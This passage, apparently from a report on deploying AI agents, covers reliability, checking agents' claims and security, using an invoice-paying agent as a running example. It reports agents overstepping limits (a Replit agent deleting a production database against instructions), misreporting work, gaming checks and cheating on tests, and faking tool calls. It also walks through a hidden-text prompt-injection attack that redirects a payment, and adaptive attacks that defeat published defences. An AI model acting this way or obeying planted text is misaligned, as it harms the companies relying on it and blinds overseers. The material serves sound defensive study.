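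That last result is fragile because it disappears in the newer data when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times. A rising rate could also mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human time does. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI tools did much of the mathematics, which Zhao checked. Settling the matter would require running agents on the same task at several lengths.

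Even the 80 percent horizon is disputed. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) gives separate horizons for a task of average difficulty for its length and a task picked at random. For what seems to be Opus 4.5, Moss's model puts these at about 110 minutes and 5 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 42 minutes. METR researchers replied that their own method comes closer to the random task, and one of them had built a similar model that gave horizons about twice as long as METR's. A company that can't choose which invoices arrive needs the figure for a random task.

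METR's tasks can't reliably measure the time horizons of newer models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts Claude Mythos Preview's 50 percent time horizon at 16 hours or more and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Because that figure is only a lower bound, it can't show whether the gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons has narrowed. In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that requires judgement than on coding, and METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations to be useful.

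A company can't infer much about how reliably Opus 4.5 would process invoices from its 80 percent horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it is expected to complete 80 percent of the time. A clerk might need ten minutes for an invoice, which is well within that horizon, but METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. A payment system that succeeds 80 percent of the time is also useless without further checks.

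### Failures where one part hands over to another

METR's tasks involve one agent working alone. In a workflow, errors also arise when one part passes its work to the next, even if each part does what its developer intended. Suppose the company splits the job between an agent that reads invoices and another that pays them. A German supplier writes "€1.250", meaning €1,250. The first agent copies the text exactly, and the second reads the point as a decimal point and pays €1.25.

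A retry can repeat an action that already succeeded, even if the agent's reasoning was correct throughout. For example, a bank carries out a payment to a supplier, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The harness records a failure and sends the request again, so the bank pays the supplier twice.

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes how an agent can also get worse through unannounced changes, even when nobody edits it. A provider may update the model, a data source may go stale or a permission may expire. In the legal department of an aerospace company, staff had built an agent that handled sensitive work. When someone asked how anyone would notice if it stopped working correctly, nobody could answer. If the invoice agent's supplier file stopped updating in March, the agent would keep sending payments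 to the account numbers from March and reporting success.

Finally, an agent can treat an earlier agent's guess as fact. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents did not check whether the earlier evidence had any substance, and the chain produced a confident answer. The paying agent faces the same problem when it receives "supplier verified" without the supporting evidence.

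The best-known attempt to sort such failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025). For the first version, expert annotators studied runs from five open-source frameworks on 150 tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). They identified 14 kinds of failure and sorted them into flaws in design and specification, misalignment between agents, and weak checking or stopping rules. The researchers also tried defining the agents' roles more clearly and coordinating them better, but these measures alone were not enough. The dataset later grew to 1,642 runs from seven frameworks, labelled by a language model, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

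Cemri and colleagues concluded that better underlying models would not remove every kind of failure, because a group with competent members can still fail if it is badly organised. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes this conclusion to support its own design, in which several agents do each piece of work and their answers are compared. The original evidence comes from models available in 2025, so it doesn't measure how often current ones fail in these ways. But the argument about organisation doesn't depend on the model, because an agent that reads amounts and an agent that pays them can each do their own job perfectly and still interpret a decimal point differently.

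Later work using the same categories suggests that checking is a weak spot. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports a prevalence of 9.1 percent for checks that approved wrong output and 6.8 percent for agents that went ahead without asking about unclear instructions. It also found that checking failures strongly predicted failure of the whole task. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for groups of agents, found that faulty runs often finish without an error message. Language models that judged the causes of failure also disagreed with one another on the same material, which is a reason for caution about the larger, machine-labelled dataset.

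### Containing an error before it spreads

Engineers have long built systems out of parts that sometimes fail, and most of their methods work for agents too. One is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the job's state that the harness can return to. Suppose the company divides the 20 steps into four stages of five, follows each stage with a perfect check, and lets the agent repeat a failed stage once. A stage fails 2.5 percent of the time and fails twice in a row about 0.06 percent of the time. Only two or three of the 1,000 invoices would still fail, and the checks would flag them for a clerk. But real checks miss some errors, and a checkpoint saved after a missed error preserves it. The second attempt may also repeat the first mistake if a blurred scan caused it.

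If a stage includes a payment, repeating it could pay the supplier twice. To prevent this, the harness attaches a unique key to the payment request, such as one built from the supplier's number and the invoice number. The bank's system stores the key with the first payment. When a second request arrives with the same key, the system returns the first result and moves no money. Engineers call a request that is safe to repeat in this way "idempotent". Ordinary code has to create the key before the first attempt and reuse it on every retry. If the model made up a new key each time, the bank would treat each retry as a new payment.

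A staged commit separates preparing a change from putting it into effect. The agent drafts the payment and the ledger entry, and the harness releases them only after code checks that they agree with each other and with the purchase order. Errors found in the draft are easy to fix. But the bank and the ledger belong to different organisations, so they can't change at exactly the same moment. The harness marks the invoice "payment pending" before it contacts the bank, then updates the entry when the bank replies. If the connection drops in between, the pending mark shows that somebody needs to ask the bank whether the payment went through.

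Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state. It works well for files and databases, but it can't recall an email or a settled payment, and restoring only one part of a workflow can create new errors. If the company rolls its ledger back to Monday, the ledger loses its record of payments the bank made on Tuesday. The agent then finds those invoices unpaid and pays them again, unless the bank still recognises the keys that identify the original payments.

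None of these methods detects a supplier file that stopped updating in March. *Toward Continuous Assurance* proposes detecting such problems with a "readiness contract", a list of conditions that software tests on a schedule and after every known change. The list might require that the data is recent, each tool returns the expected fields, the agent handles a few sample cases correctly and a named person receives any warning. The prototype gave the expected result in all six test scenarios, but its developers wrote the scenarios, so its detection rate in real use is unknown.

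### What an independent check can do

Suppose the company adds a check before each payment, and the check catches 90 percent of the agent's errors. Of the 95 bad invoices, 9 or 10 would get through. A second check of the same quality would leave about one, provided that it is as likely to catch the errors the first check missed as any others.

That condition often fails. Suppose 40 of the 95 errors come from invoices that would mislead almost any reader, such as scans on which a 1 looks like a 7. If the check catches 90 percent of the other 55 errors but only 10 percent of these 40, about 42 bad invoices get through. A second check with the same weakness would still leave about 33. The company might not discover this in testing, because a check can catch 90 percent of artificial errors and still miss the ones the agent actually makes.

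A checker that is a second copy of the same model is prone to the same errors, since both copies had the same training and read the same scan. Sinha and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among several answers from a model only slightly lengthened the chains it could complete. Voting should have helped much more if the errors had been independent. A better check uses evidence that doesn't depend on how a model reads the scan. For example, code can compare the account number with the supplier file, and a warehouse record can confirm that the chairs arrived.

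Parts that each work correctly can still produce a bad result together, so *The Ineliminable Anchor* calls for checks on the whole system as well as at each hand-over. The company could, for example, compare the month's bank statement with its purchase orders, which would reveal a double payment even if every request had looked valid.

### Actions that nobody can undo

In July 2025, a Replit agent that was helping the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin build an application deleted a production database against instructions. According to Lemkin's public account, the agent then wrongly told him that a rollback could not restore the database. He tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from production ones.

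The product rule counts every failure equally, but Lemkin would have lost only a few minutes if the agent had deleted a development copy instead. The deletion was serious because the agent could reach live data in a single step, with no intermediate stage where someone could stop it. Lemkin was lucky that an earlier copy survived. A backup is reliable protection only if the agent's own credentials can't delete it.

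The agent's mistake about the rollback also shows why a company shouldn't let the model decide which actions are reversible. Developers can list the irreversible ones in the harness in advance. The invoice agent's harness could then hold all payments until five o'clock, when code checks the whole batch and a clerk looks at anything unusual. Suppliers would be paid a few hours later, but the company could easily cancel a bad payment before it went out.

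## Checking work that the agent reports as done

Retries, rollbacks and checkpoints help only if the harness or a person finds out that a step went wrong, and often their only evidence is the agent's closing message. The rest of the workflow acts on that message even if it is wrong, for example if it reports a payment that the bank rejected.

An agent's report can be accurate or inaccurate regardless of whether the work was done correctly. Suppose the bank rejects a payment to the chair firm. If the agent reports the rejection, the clerk can sort it out that afternoon. If it reports "Invoice paid", the company learns of the problem weeks later, when the chair firm sends a reminder. The agent might also pay the right amount to the right account but report that it compared the invoice with the delivery note, which it never opened. The company loses nothing on that invoice, but a clerk who reads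 the report will skip the comparison, believing the agent has already made it.

### How often the reports are wrong

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 reports that agents had written for real programmers and compared them with the records of what the agents had done. Thirty-seven percent contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

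The researchers also studied cases in which an agent conceded after a user challenged its claim. Much of the work in these cases was genuine. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository. Another reported that a fix was running in production and healthy, but the health check had covered the previous version. The 37 percent includes small slips, such as a wrong count, as well as fixes that did not work. All the sessions came from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs, so the rate in private company work may differ.

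Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked twelve models to review collections of files, for example to audit the code of a billing service, and recorded which files each agent opened. In 68 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread, although every collection was small enough for the model to take in at once. The agent claimed to have reviewed everything in just over half of these incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in more than a quarter, and disclosed it in only about a fifth.

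The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77 percent, but their readers knew to look again. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more likely to disclose an incomplete review. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to everyday work.

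Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for reports that look successful, though they did not test this. They note that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and that it then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave a misleading report in 94 percent of their incomplete runs.

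### Four ways to a false "done"

Suppose the company asks the agent to compare the ledger with the bank statement at the end of the month and report whether they agree. The agent could wrongly report that they do in at least four ways:

- Honest error: it goes through every line but takes a refund for a payment, and the totals happen to match.
- Unmentioned shortcut: it compares the first 200 lines, finds no difference and reports on all 1,000.
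- Fabricated output: the statement fails to download, and the agent fills in a plausible closing balance.
- Gaming the check: the harness accepts the job once the difference is zero, so the agent adds a "miscellaneous" entry that makes it zero.

"Honest" here means only that the agent did the work it reported. An investigator can often tell the four problems apart without guessing at intentions, because each leaves a different trace in the log: an error appears as a wrong step, a shortcut as missing steps, a fabrication as a number that no tool returned, and gaming as an action whose only purpose is to pass the check.

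Code can catch inaccurate reports by counting the lines that the agent compared and rejecting any figure that doesn't match a tool result. To prevent gaming, the company instead has to keep the agent from influencing the check, for example by blocking new ledger entries during the comparison.

It is sometimes unclear whether an agent misread its evidence or took a shortcut. In one case from Yang and colleagues' collection, an agent ran a program that looks for errors in code and filtered the output down to one line, which listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean", but that line showed only that the program had run, and a later check found an error.

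### Research pipelines

When an agent does research, its output is a report, and usually there are no known answers to check it against. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) got around this by giving an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers and asking the researchers who wrote them to grade its attempts. One question was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and controlled. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has shifted away from what the model was built for. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness, had six days per question, $3,000 of model usage, rented processors and web access.

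The agent did all the engineering. It searched the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The original authors then scored the papers 2 (reject) and 1 (strong reject) out of 6.

The graders found the agent's initial ideas reasonable and close to their own early approaches. But the agent tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped them when the results were disappointing and then overstated the negative findings. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, objected to the "huge leap" from a few failed signals to the conclusion that no such signal could work. In that run, the agent discarded all six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Both runs ended with over half of the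 model budget unspent.

The agent's reporting, however, was sound. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented results to tell a better story. It had replaced attractive claims with less interesting negative ones. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check them, caught all five. A company that checked only whether the papers matched the logs would have accepted both papers.

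The agent also asked a model to review its drafts, and this reviewer saw only the finished document. It never recommended acceptance in as many as 15 rounds. It raised many of the experts' objections, mixed in with minor ones, but the agent responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. The agent also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the stricter reviewer would have recognised a good one.

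Two questions are a small sample, and the graders had already answered them in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Most of the weaknesses reappeared when GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the second question in OpenAI's own harness.

Older systems have taken shortcuts without reporting them. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source programs that carry a project from idea to paper, for four faults. The tests used a pattern-recognition task invented for the study, which the underlying models could not have seen before.

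When the instructions listed the best previous scores, The AI Scientist v2 took 47 percent of its benchmarks from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18 percent when they didn't. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four benchmarks on the list. Neither system seemed to pick metrics to make its results look better, though Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order in which the instructions named the metrics.

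To catch data leakage, the use of test data in training, the researchers put wrong labels on 20 or 30 percent of the test data. A method that is trained and tested properly should then score no more than about 80 or 70 percent, respectively. They found no leakage, but The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97 percent or more in four of 20 runs. In those runs it had used only part of the data or made up new data, and its papers did not always mention this.

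The last fault was picking a method by its score on the final test. This inflates the score, since part of any top score is luck. Luo and colleagues gave each system five versions of a project and swapped the test scores, so that the version with the worst results in training had the best score on the test. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that version before the swap, but chose it 49 percent of the time afterwards.

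Readers of the finished papers would have had little chance of noticing these four faults. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect them in a set of projects, half of which were faulty. The model was right 51 percent of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74 percent of the time when also given the logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it wrongly flagged 30 percent of the sound projects. If only one project in ten were faulty, it would flag about 35 of every 100, and about 27 of those flags would be false alarms.

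Yang and colleagues have since built a detector that compares each claim in a coding agent's report with the log. It found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The detector uses GPT-6 Astra, which found only 60 percent when the researchers simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. The detector works through a list of common kinds of false claim, which may explain the difference. But the same team labelled the claims and built the detector, so the labels and the detector may share some mistakes.

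### When gaming distorts the measurement

Cheating on tests also makes an agent's abilities harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods the task ruled out. The model sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

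| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed without cheating |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining attempts are representative |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range | A passing score means the job got done |

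METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its leading competitors.

Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for a company that wants to delegate work, because an agent that only makes an invoice look paid has not done the job. But the resulting figure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks legitimately if cheating had been impossible. METR notes that the wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. All three estimates depend on detection, because any cheating that METR missed counted as success.

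METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But it warned that a later model that appears to cheat less may have learned to avoid detection. Logs help only if agents can't fake them. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls.

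### What each kind of check can establish

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it can miss | Cost compared with the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | The output is right in the cases tested | Other cases; tests that the agent could see or change | Low, once somebody has written them |
| Formal proof | The stated result follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the statement is the one people meant | Low to run, often high to write |
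| Reconciliation with an independent source | Two separate records agree | Anything wrong in both | Low |
| Re-running an experiment | The result recurs | A flawed method, which recurs too | About the same |
| Second model | Another reading found no problem | Errors that both models make | Low |
| Human expert | A knowledgeable person finds the work sound and useful | Details that the expert has no time or records to examine | High |

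Checking takes little effort when somebody can test a result without repeating the work. The invoice agent takes about 20,000 steps to handle a month's invoices, but code can compare 1,000 ledger entries with the bank statement in seconds, however the agent arrived at them. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, a simple program could have caught that both papers ran over the nine-page limit, but judging whether the papers answered their questions required people who had spent months on the same problems. The agent had supplied a script that reproduced every result, so re-running the experiments would not have shown that they were badly chosen.

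Even experts disagree when they judge research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

In mathematics, machine checks can save reviewers a lot of work. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs "is hard to establish without expert review". In October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced in an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language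 that lets a computer check every step.

Readers don't have to trust the model's reasoning when a result has a Lean proof, and checking the result can take less time than finding it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to write and verify the formal version.

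Results without a Lean proof still need expert readers. A day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. It says Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, found seven relevant and saw that only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious.

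A Lean proof can also be right while the paper that comes with it is wrong. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the argument in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Until somebody checks the written argument separately, mathematicians who build on it can't rely on the Lean check to show that it is correct.

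Lean also doesn't verify how the model found a proof. OpenAI said that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until outsiders can run the model and replicate the results.

The invoice agent has to judge whether a new supplier is genuine, and this is the one judgement it makes that no quick check can settle. Comparing the ledger with the bank statement doesn't help, because a payment to a fraudster appears in both. A second model would read the same convincing invoice. A clerk can consult the company register, ring a number found somewhere other than on the invoice and ask the colleague who supposedly placed the order. These checks take longer than the agent's own work on the invoice, and they may miss a patient fraudster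 who has registered a real company. But if only a dozen of the month's 1,000 invoices come from new suppliers, the clerk can check all of them and leave the totals to software.

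## Security: hostile instructions and misuse

Fraud differs from accidental errors, such as those caused by blurred scans, because a fraudster searches for whatever the agent handles worst. Suppose that a certain invoice layout leads the agent to pay the wrong account, and that one supplier invoice in 10,000 has this layout by chance. The company then makes one such payment about every ten months. But a fraudster who discovers the layout will use it on every invoice he sends.

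An agent's reliability depends on its average chance of doing something harmful across the inputs that ordinary business produces, while its security depends on the highest chance among the inputs that an adversary can find and send. A test on 1,000 typical invoices gives a good estimate of the average but almost no information about the maximum.

Security tests for agents also have to cover the agent's actions, because checking only its text can miss a data leak. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers politely while it sends private data out through a tool call.

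### Three adversaries

An agent's adversary may be any of the following:

- An outsider who controls something the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a code file.
- An authorised user who turns the agent to harm, such as an employee who has it pay a friend's company, or a customer of an AI developer who uses it to break into networks.
- A supplier whose tool, software package or model is compromised, whether or not the supplier knows it.

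An outsider has no authority over the agent and has to trick it into cooperating, while a user already has authority and can simply give it orders. A supplier's component runs inside the company's system, where it may be able to do harm without influencing the model.

### Why planted instructions work

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A correctly written payment program treats a supplier's account number only as data, so nothing the supplier types in that field can change what the program does. Attackers used to type commands into web forms, and the databases behind those forms ran them. Programmers fixed this by sending the program's command and the user's text to the database separately.

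Language models have no equivalent separation, because the company's instructions, the invoice and the database results reach the model as one stream of text. Developers put markers around the different parts and train the model to give the company's instructions priority, but this is a learned tendency that no other part of the system enforces.

Attackers exploit this by imitating the parts of the prompt that the model trusts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analyses a public competition in attacking agents, found that fake system instructions were among the most common strategies. Variants of this strategy worked against every model and every target behaviour. Other attackers wrote text that resembled the model's own reasoning, to make it appear that a forbidden action had already passed a check. Although a harness can delete genuine markers from an incoming email,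 it can't remove every phrase that resembles an instruction.

The company also cannot tell the agent to ignore all instructions in invoices, because the agent is supposed to follow some of them, such as "Pay within 30 days" and "quote this reference number". The agent has to judge which requests a supplier may legitimately make, and a fraudster will try to make his request look legitimate.

### From the email to the payment

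Suppose a fraudster gets hold of a genuine €4,200 invoice before the chair firm sends it. He replaces the account number with his own, adds a paragraph in white text on a white background, and emails the altered invoice to the company.

The harness converts the attachment to plain text, without the colours that hid the paragraph, so the paragraph appears in the prompt next to the amount and the date. A clerk who opened the same file would see an ordinary invoice. The agent then looks up the supplier, the purchase order and the delivery note. All three match the invoice, because the order is real and the chairs have arrived.

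The agent finds that the account number on the invoice differs from the one in the supplier file. The company's instructions require it to send such an invoice to a clerk. But the hidden paragraph presents the new account as already approved and the difference as expected. If the model treats this as information from the company, it returns a tool call with the right amount but the wrong account.

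The harness receives a correctly formatted request and submits it with the company's own credentials. The bank login accepts any account number, so nothing in the setup described so far would stop the payment. The agent then marks the invoice as paid and, if the paragraph included that instruction, omits the change of account from its closing message.

### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

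The fraudster could also have tried to steal information by emailing the agent an instruction to send the supplier file to an outside address. The agent can read every supplier's bank details, reads emails from strangers, and can send emails. In 2025, the software developer Simon Willison named this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta".

An agent that lacks any one of the three can't be used for this kind of theft. Without private data there is nothing worth stealing, without untrusted content an outsider has nowhere to plant the instruction, and without an outward channel the data can't leave. The outward channel is the easiest to overlook. Even if the company turned off email, the agent could put data in the reference field of a payment or in a web address it opens.

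An attacker can trick an agent into making a fraudulent payment even if the agent has no access to private data, as long as it reads the attacker's text and can make payments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes how the company tested the model, warns that injections are especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user. It adds that a single text planted on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it.

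Computer scientists call a simpler version of the problem the "confused deputy". In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, with permission to write to a protected directory that also held the system's billing records. A user without access to those records named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler used its own permission to carry out a request that the user had no right to make.

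The invoice agent is a deputy in the same sense. The fraudster can't log in to the company's bank, but the agent can, so he only needs to supply the account number. Hardy's compiler had a clear record of who had named the file. The agent instead infers what to do from a mixture of texts, so it may be impossible to tell whose request it was carrying out.

### What attackers achieved in competitions

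Much of the evidence on planted instructions comes from public competitions with prizes for breaking agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, and over 62,000 attempts got an agent to break its rules. Attackers succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions when they planted instructions in material the agent read, compared with 5.7 percent when they typed to the agent directly.

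The difference may partly reflect the different tasks in each group. It may also reflect the years developers had already spent training models to refuse bad requests from users. Similarly, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports better resistance to direct injection but concludes that security against planted text still depends on the permissions and controls around the model.

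*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition in which participants had to make an agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the final message. In one scenario, a marketing email contained planted instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

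Those rates understate how often the agents took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16 percent of attempts, but its final message met the other criteria in only about half of those. A company loses the money either way, though a message that mentions the new account might give a clerk time to call the bank.

The attackers behind these rates were also unusually well informed. Participants could read the conversation up to the point where their text would be inserted, and they knew which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn, and say the results do not measure how often real attacks occur. The invoice fraudster, by contrast, would have to guess how the company words its instructions and what its tools are called.

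### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers of defences against injection often report attack success rates close to zero, but they usually test against a fixed collection of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences were designed to stop planted instructions, others to stop users from getting forbidden content out of a model. Their automated attackers repeatedly proposed texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and altered the best ones. More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break some of the defences by hand.

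The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defences. One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model is less likely to lose track of it. Fixed attacks got past prompt-based defences of this kind as little as 1 percent of the time, while adapted attacks got past them more than 95 percent of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2 percent with fixed attacks to 96 percent with adapted ones.

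Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the same tool calls appear, they must have come from something the agent read. The automated attacker succeeded 76 percent of the time without any information about MELON. Given full details of the method, it learned to write instructions that applied only in the real run, and succeeded 95 percent of the time.

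Nasr and colleagues also tested four detectors, which are separate models that look for suspicious text. Three let through more than 90 percent of adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71 percent. Many successful attacks read like routine office policy, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate messages. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

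Their experiments show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but not what resources that would take, because they deliberately gave the attackers ample computing power. The success rates therefore don't predict how often attacks on a company would succeed, but they are a good reason to distrust a near-zero success rate from a test in which nobody adapted the attacks to the defences.

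### The newest models

Models have become much harder to mislead since those experiments. By mid-2026, Anthropic had retired the benchmark built from the 2025 competition because its models were at or near the best possible score. The replacement has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, released in July 2026. The attacker succeeded 16.5 percent of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, testing its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services.

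Results for the same model vary widely with the setting. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. VentureBeat also reported that attackers hijacked Opus 4.8's browser agent 31 percent of the time before safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser test scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2 percent in similar scenarios. According to the same article, OpenAI had conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, its current leading model, as significantly more robust to injection than Sol.

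Opus 5's low attack success rates may understate its vulnerability, because the benchmark's attacks came from a competition against other models and Gray Swan had tuned the automated attacker for Anthropic's coding test on earlier models. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks developed on weak models transfer poorly to strong ones. None of the attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, while the 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models. A very robust model will therefore do well against attacks developed on other models, and only people who attack it directly can find its own weak points. Anthropic was still setting up a public bounty for such direct attacks when it released Opus 5.

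Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times in 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a further three-week bounty for attacks on the harnesses that companies use. This should show how well deployed agents resist attacks more accurately than tests of a model without a harness.

### Robustness and capability

More capable models were only slightly more robust in these competitions. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with only 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 percent on the science test, but attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. In the 2025 competition, GPT-4.5 was also not correspondingly harder to break than GPT-4o, despite being about ten times the size.

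Within one developer's range, the stronger model is usually the safer choice. In the later competition, attacks succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against Opus 4.5, 1.0 percent against the mid-range Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 percent against the small Haiku 4.5. The three versions of GPT-5.6 follow the same order in Anthropic's comparison, although Sol did no better there than its predecessor GPT-5.5, at 20.8 percent. Anthropic's coding test was an exception, with Sonnet 5 slightly more robust than Opus 5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than raw capability. The newer figures are consistent with that, since Opus models improved sharply from one release to the next while GPT models, tested on the same attacks over the same period, barely changed.

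### One attempt and many

An attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, applied to the attacker instead of the agent. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the probability over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1 percent success rate as a meaningful risk.

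In practice, attempts are not independent, and measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The table also includes figures for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports on another Gray Swan benchmark.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
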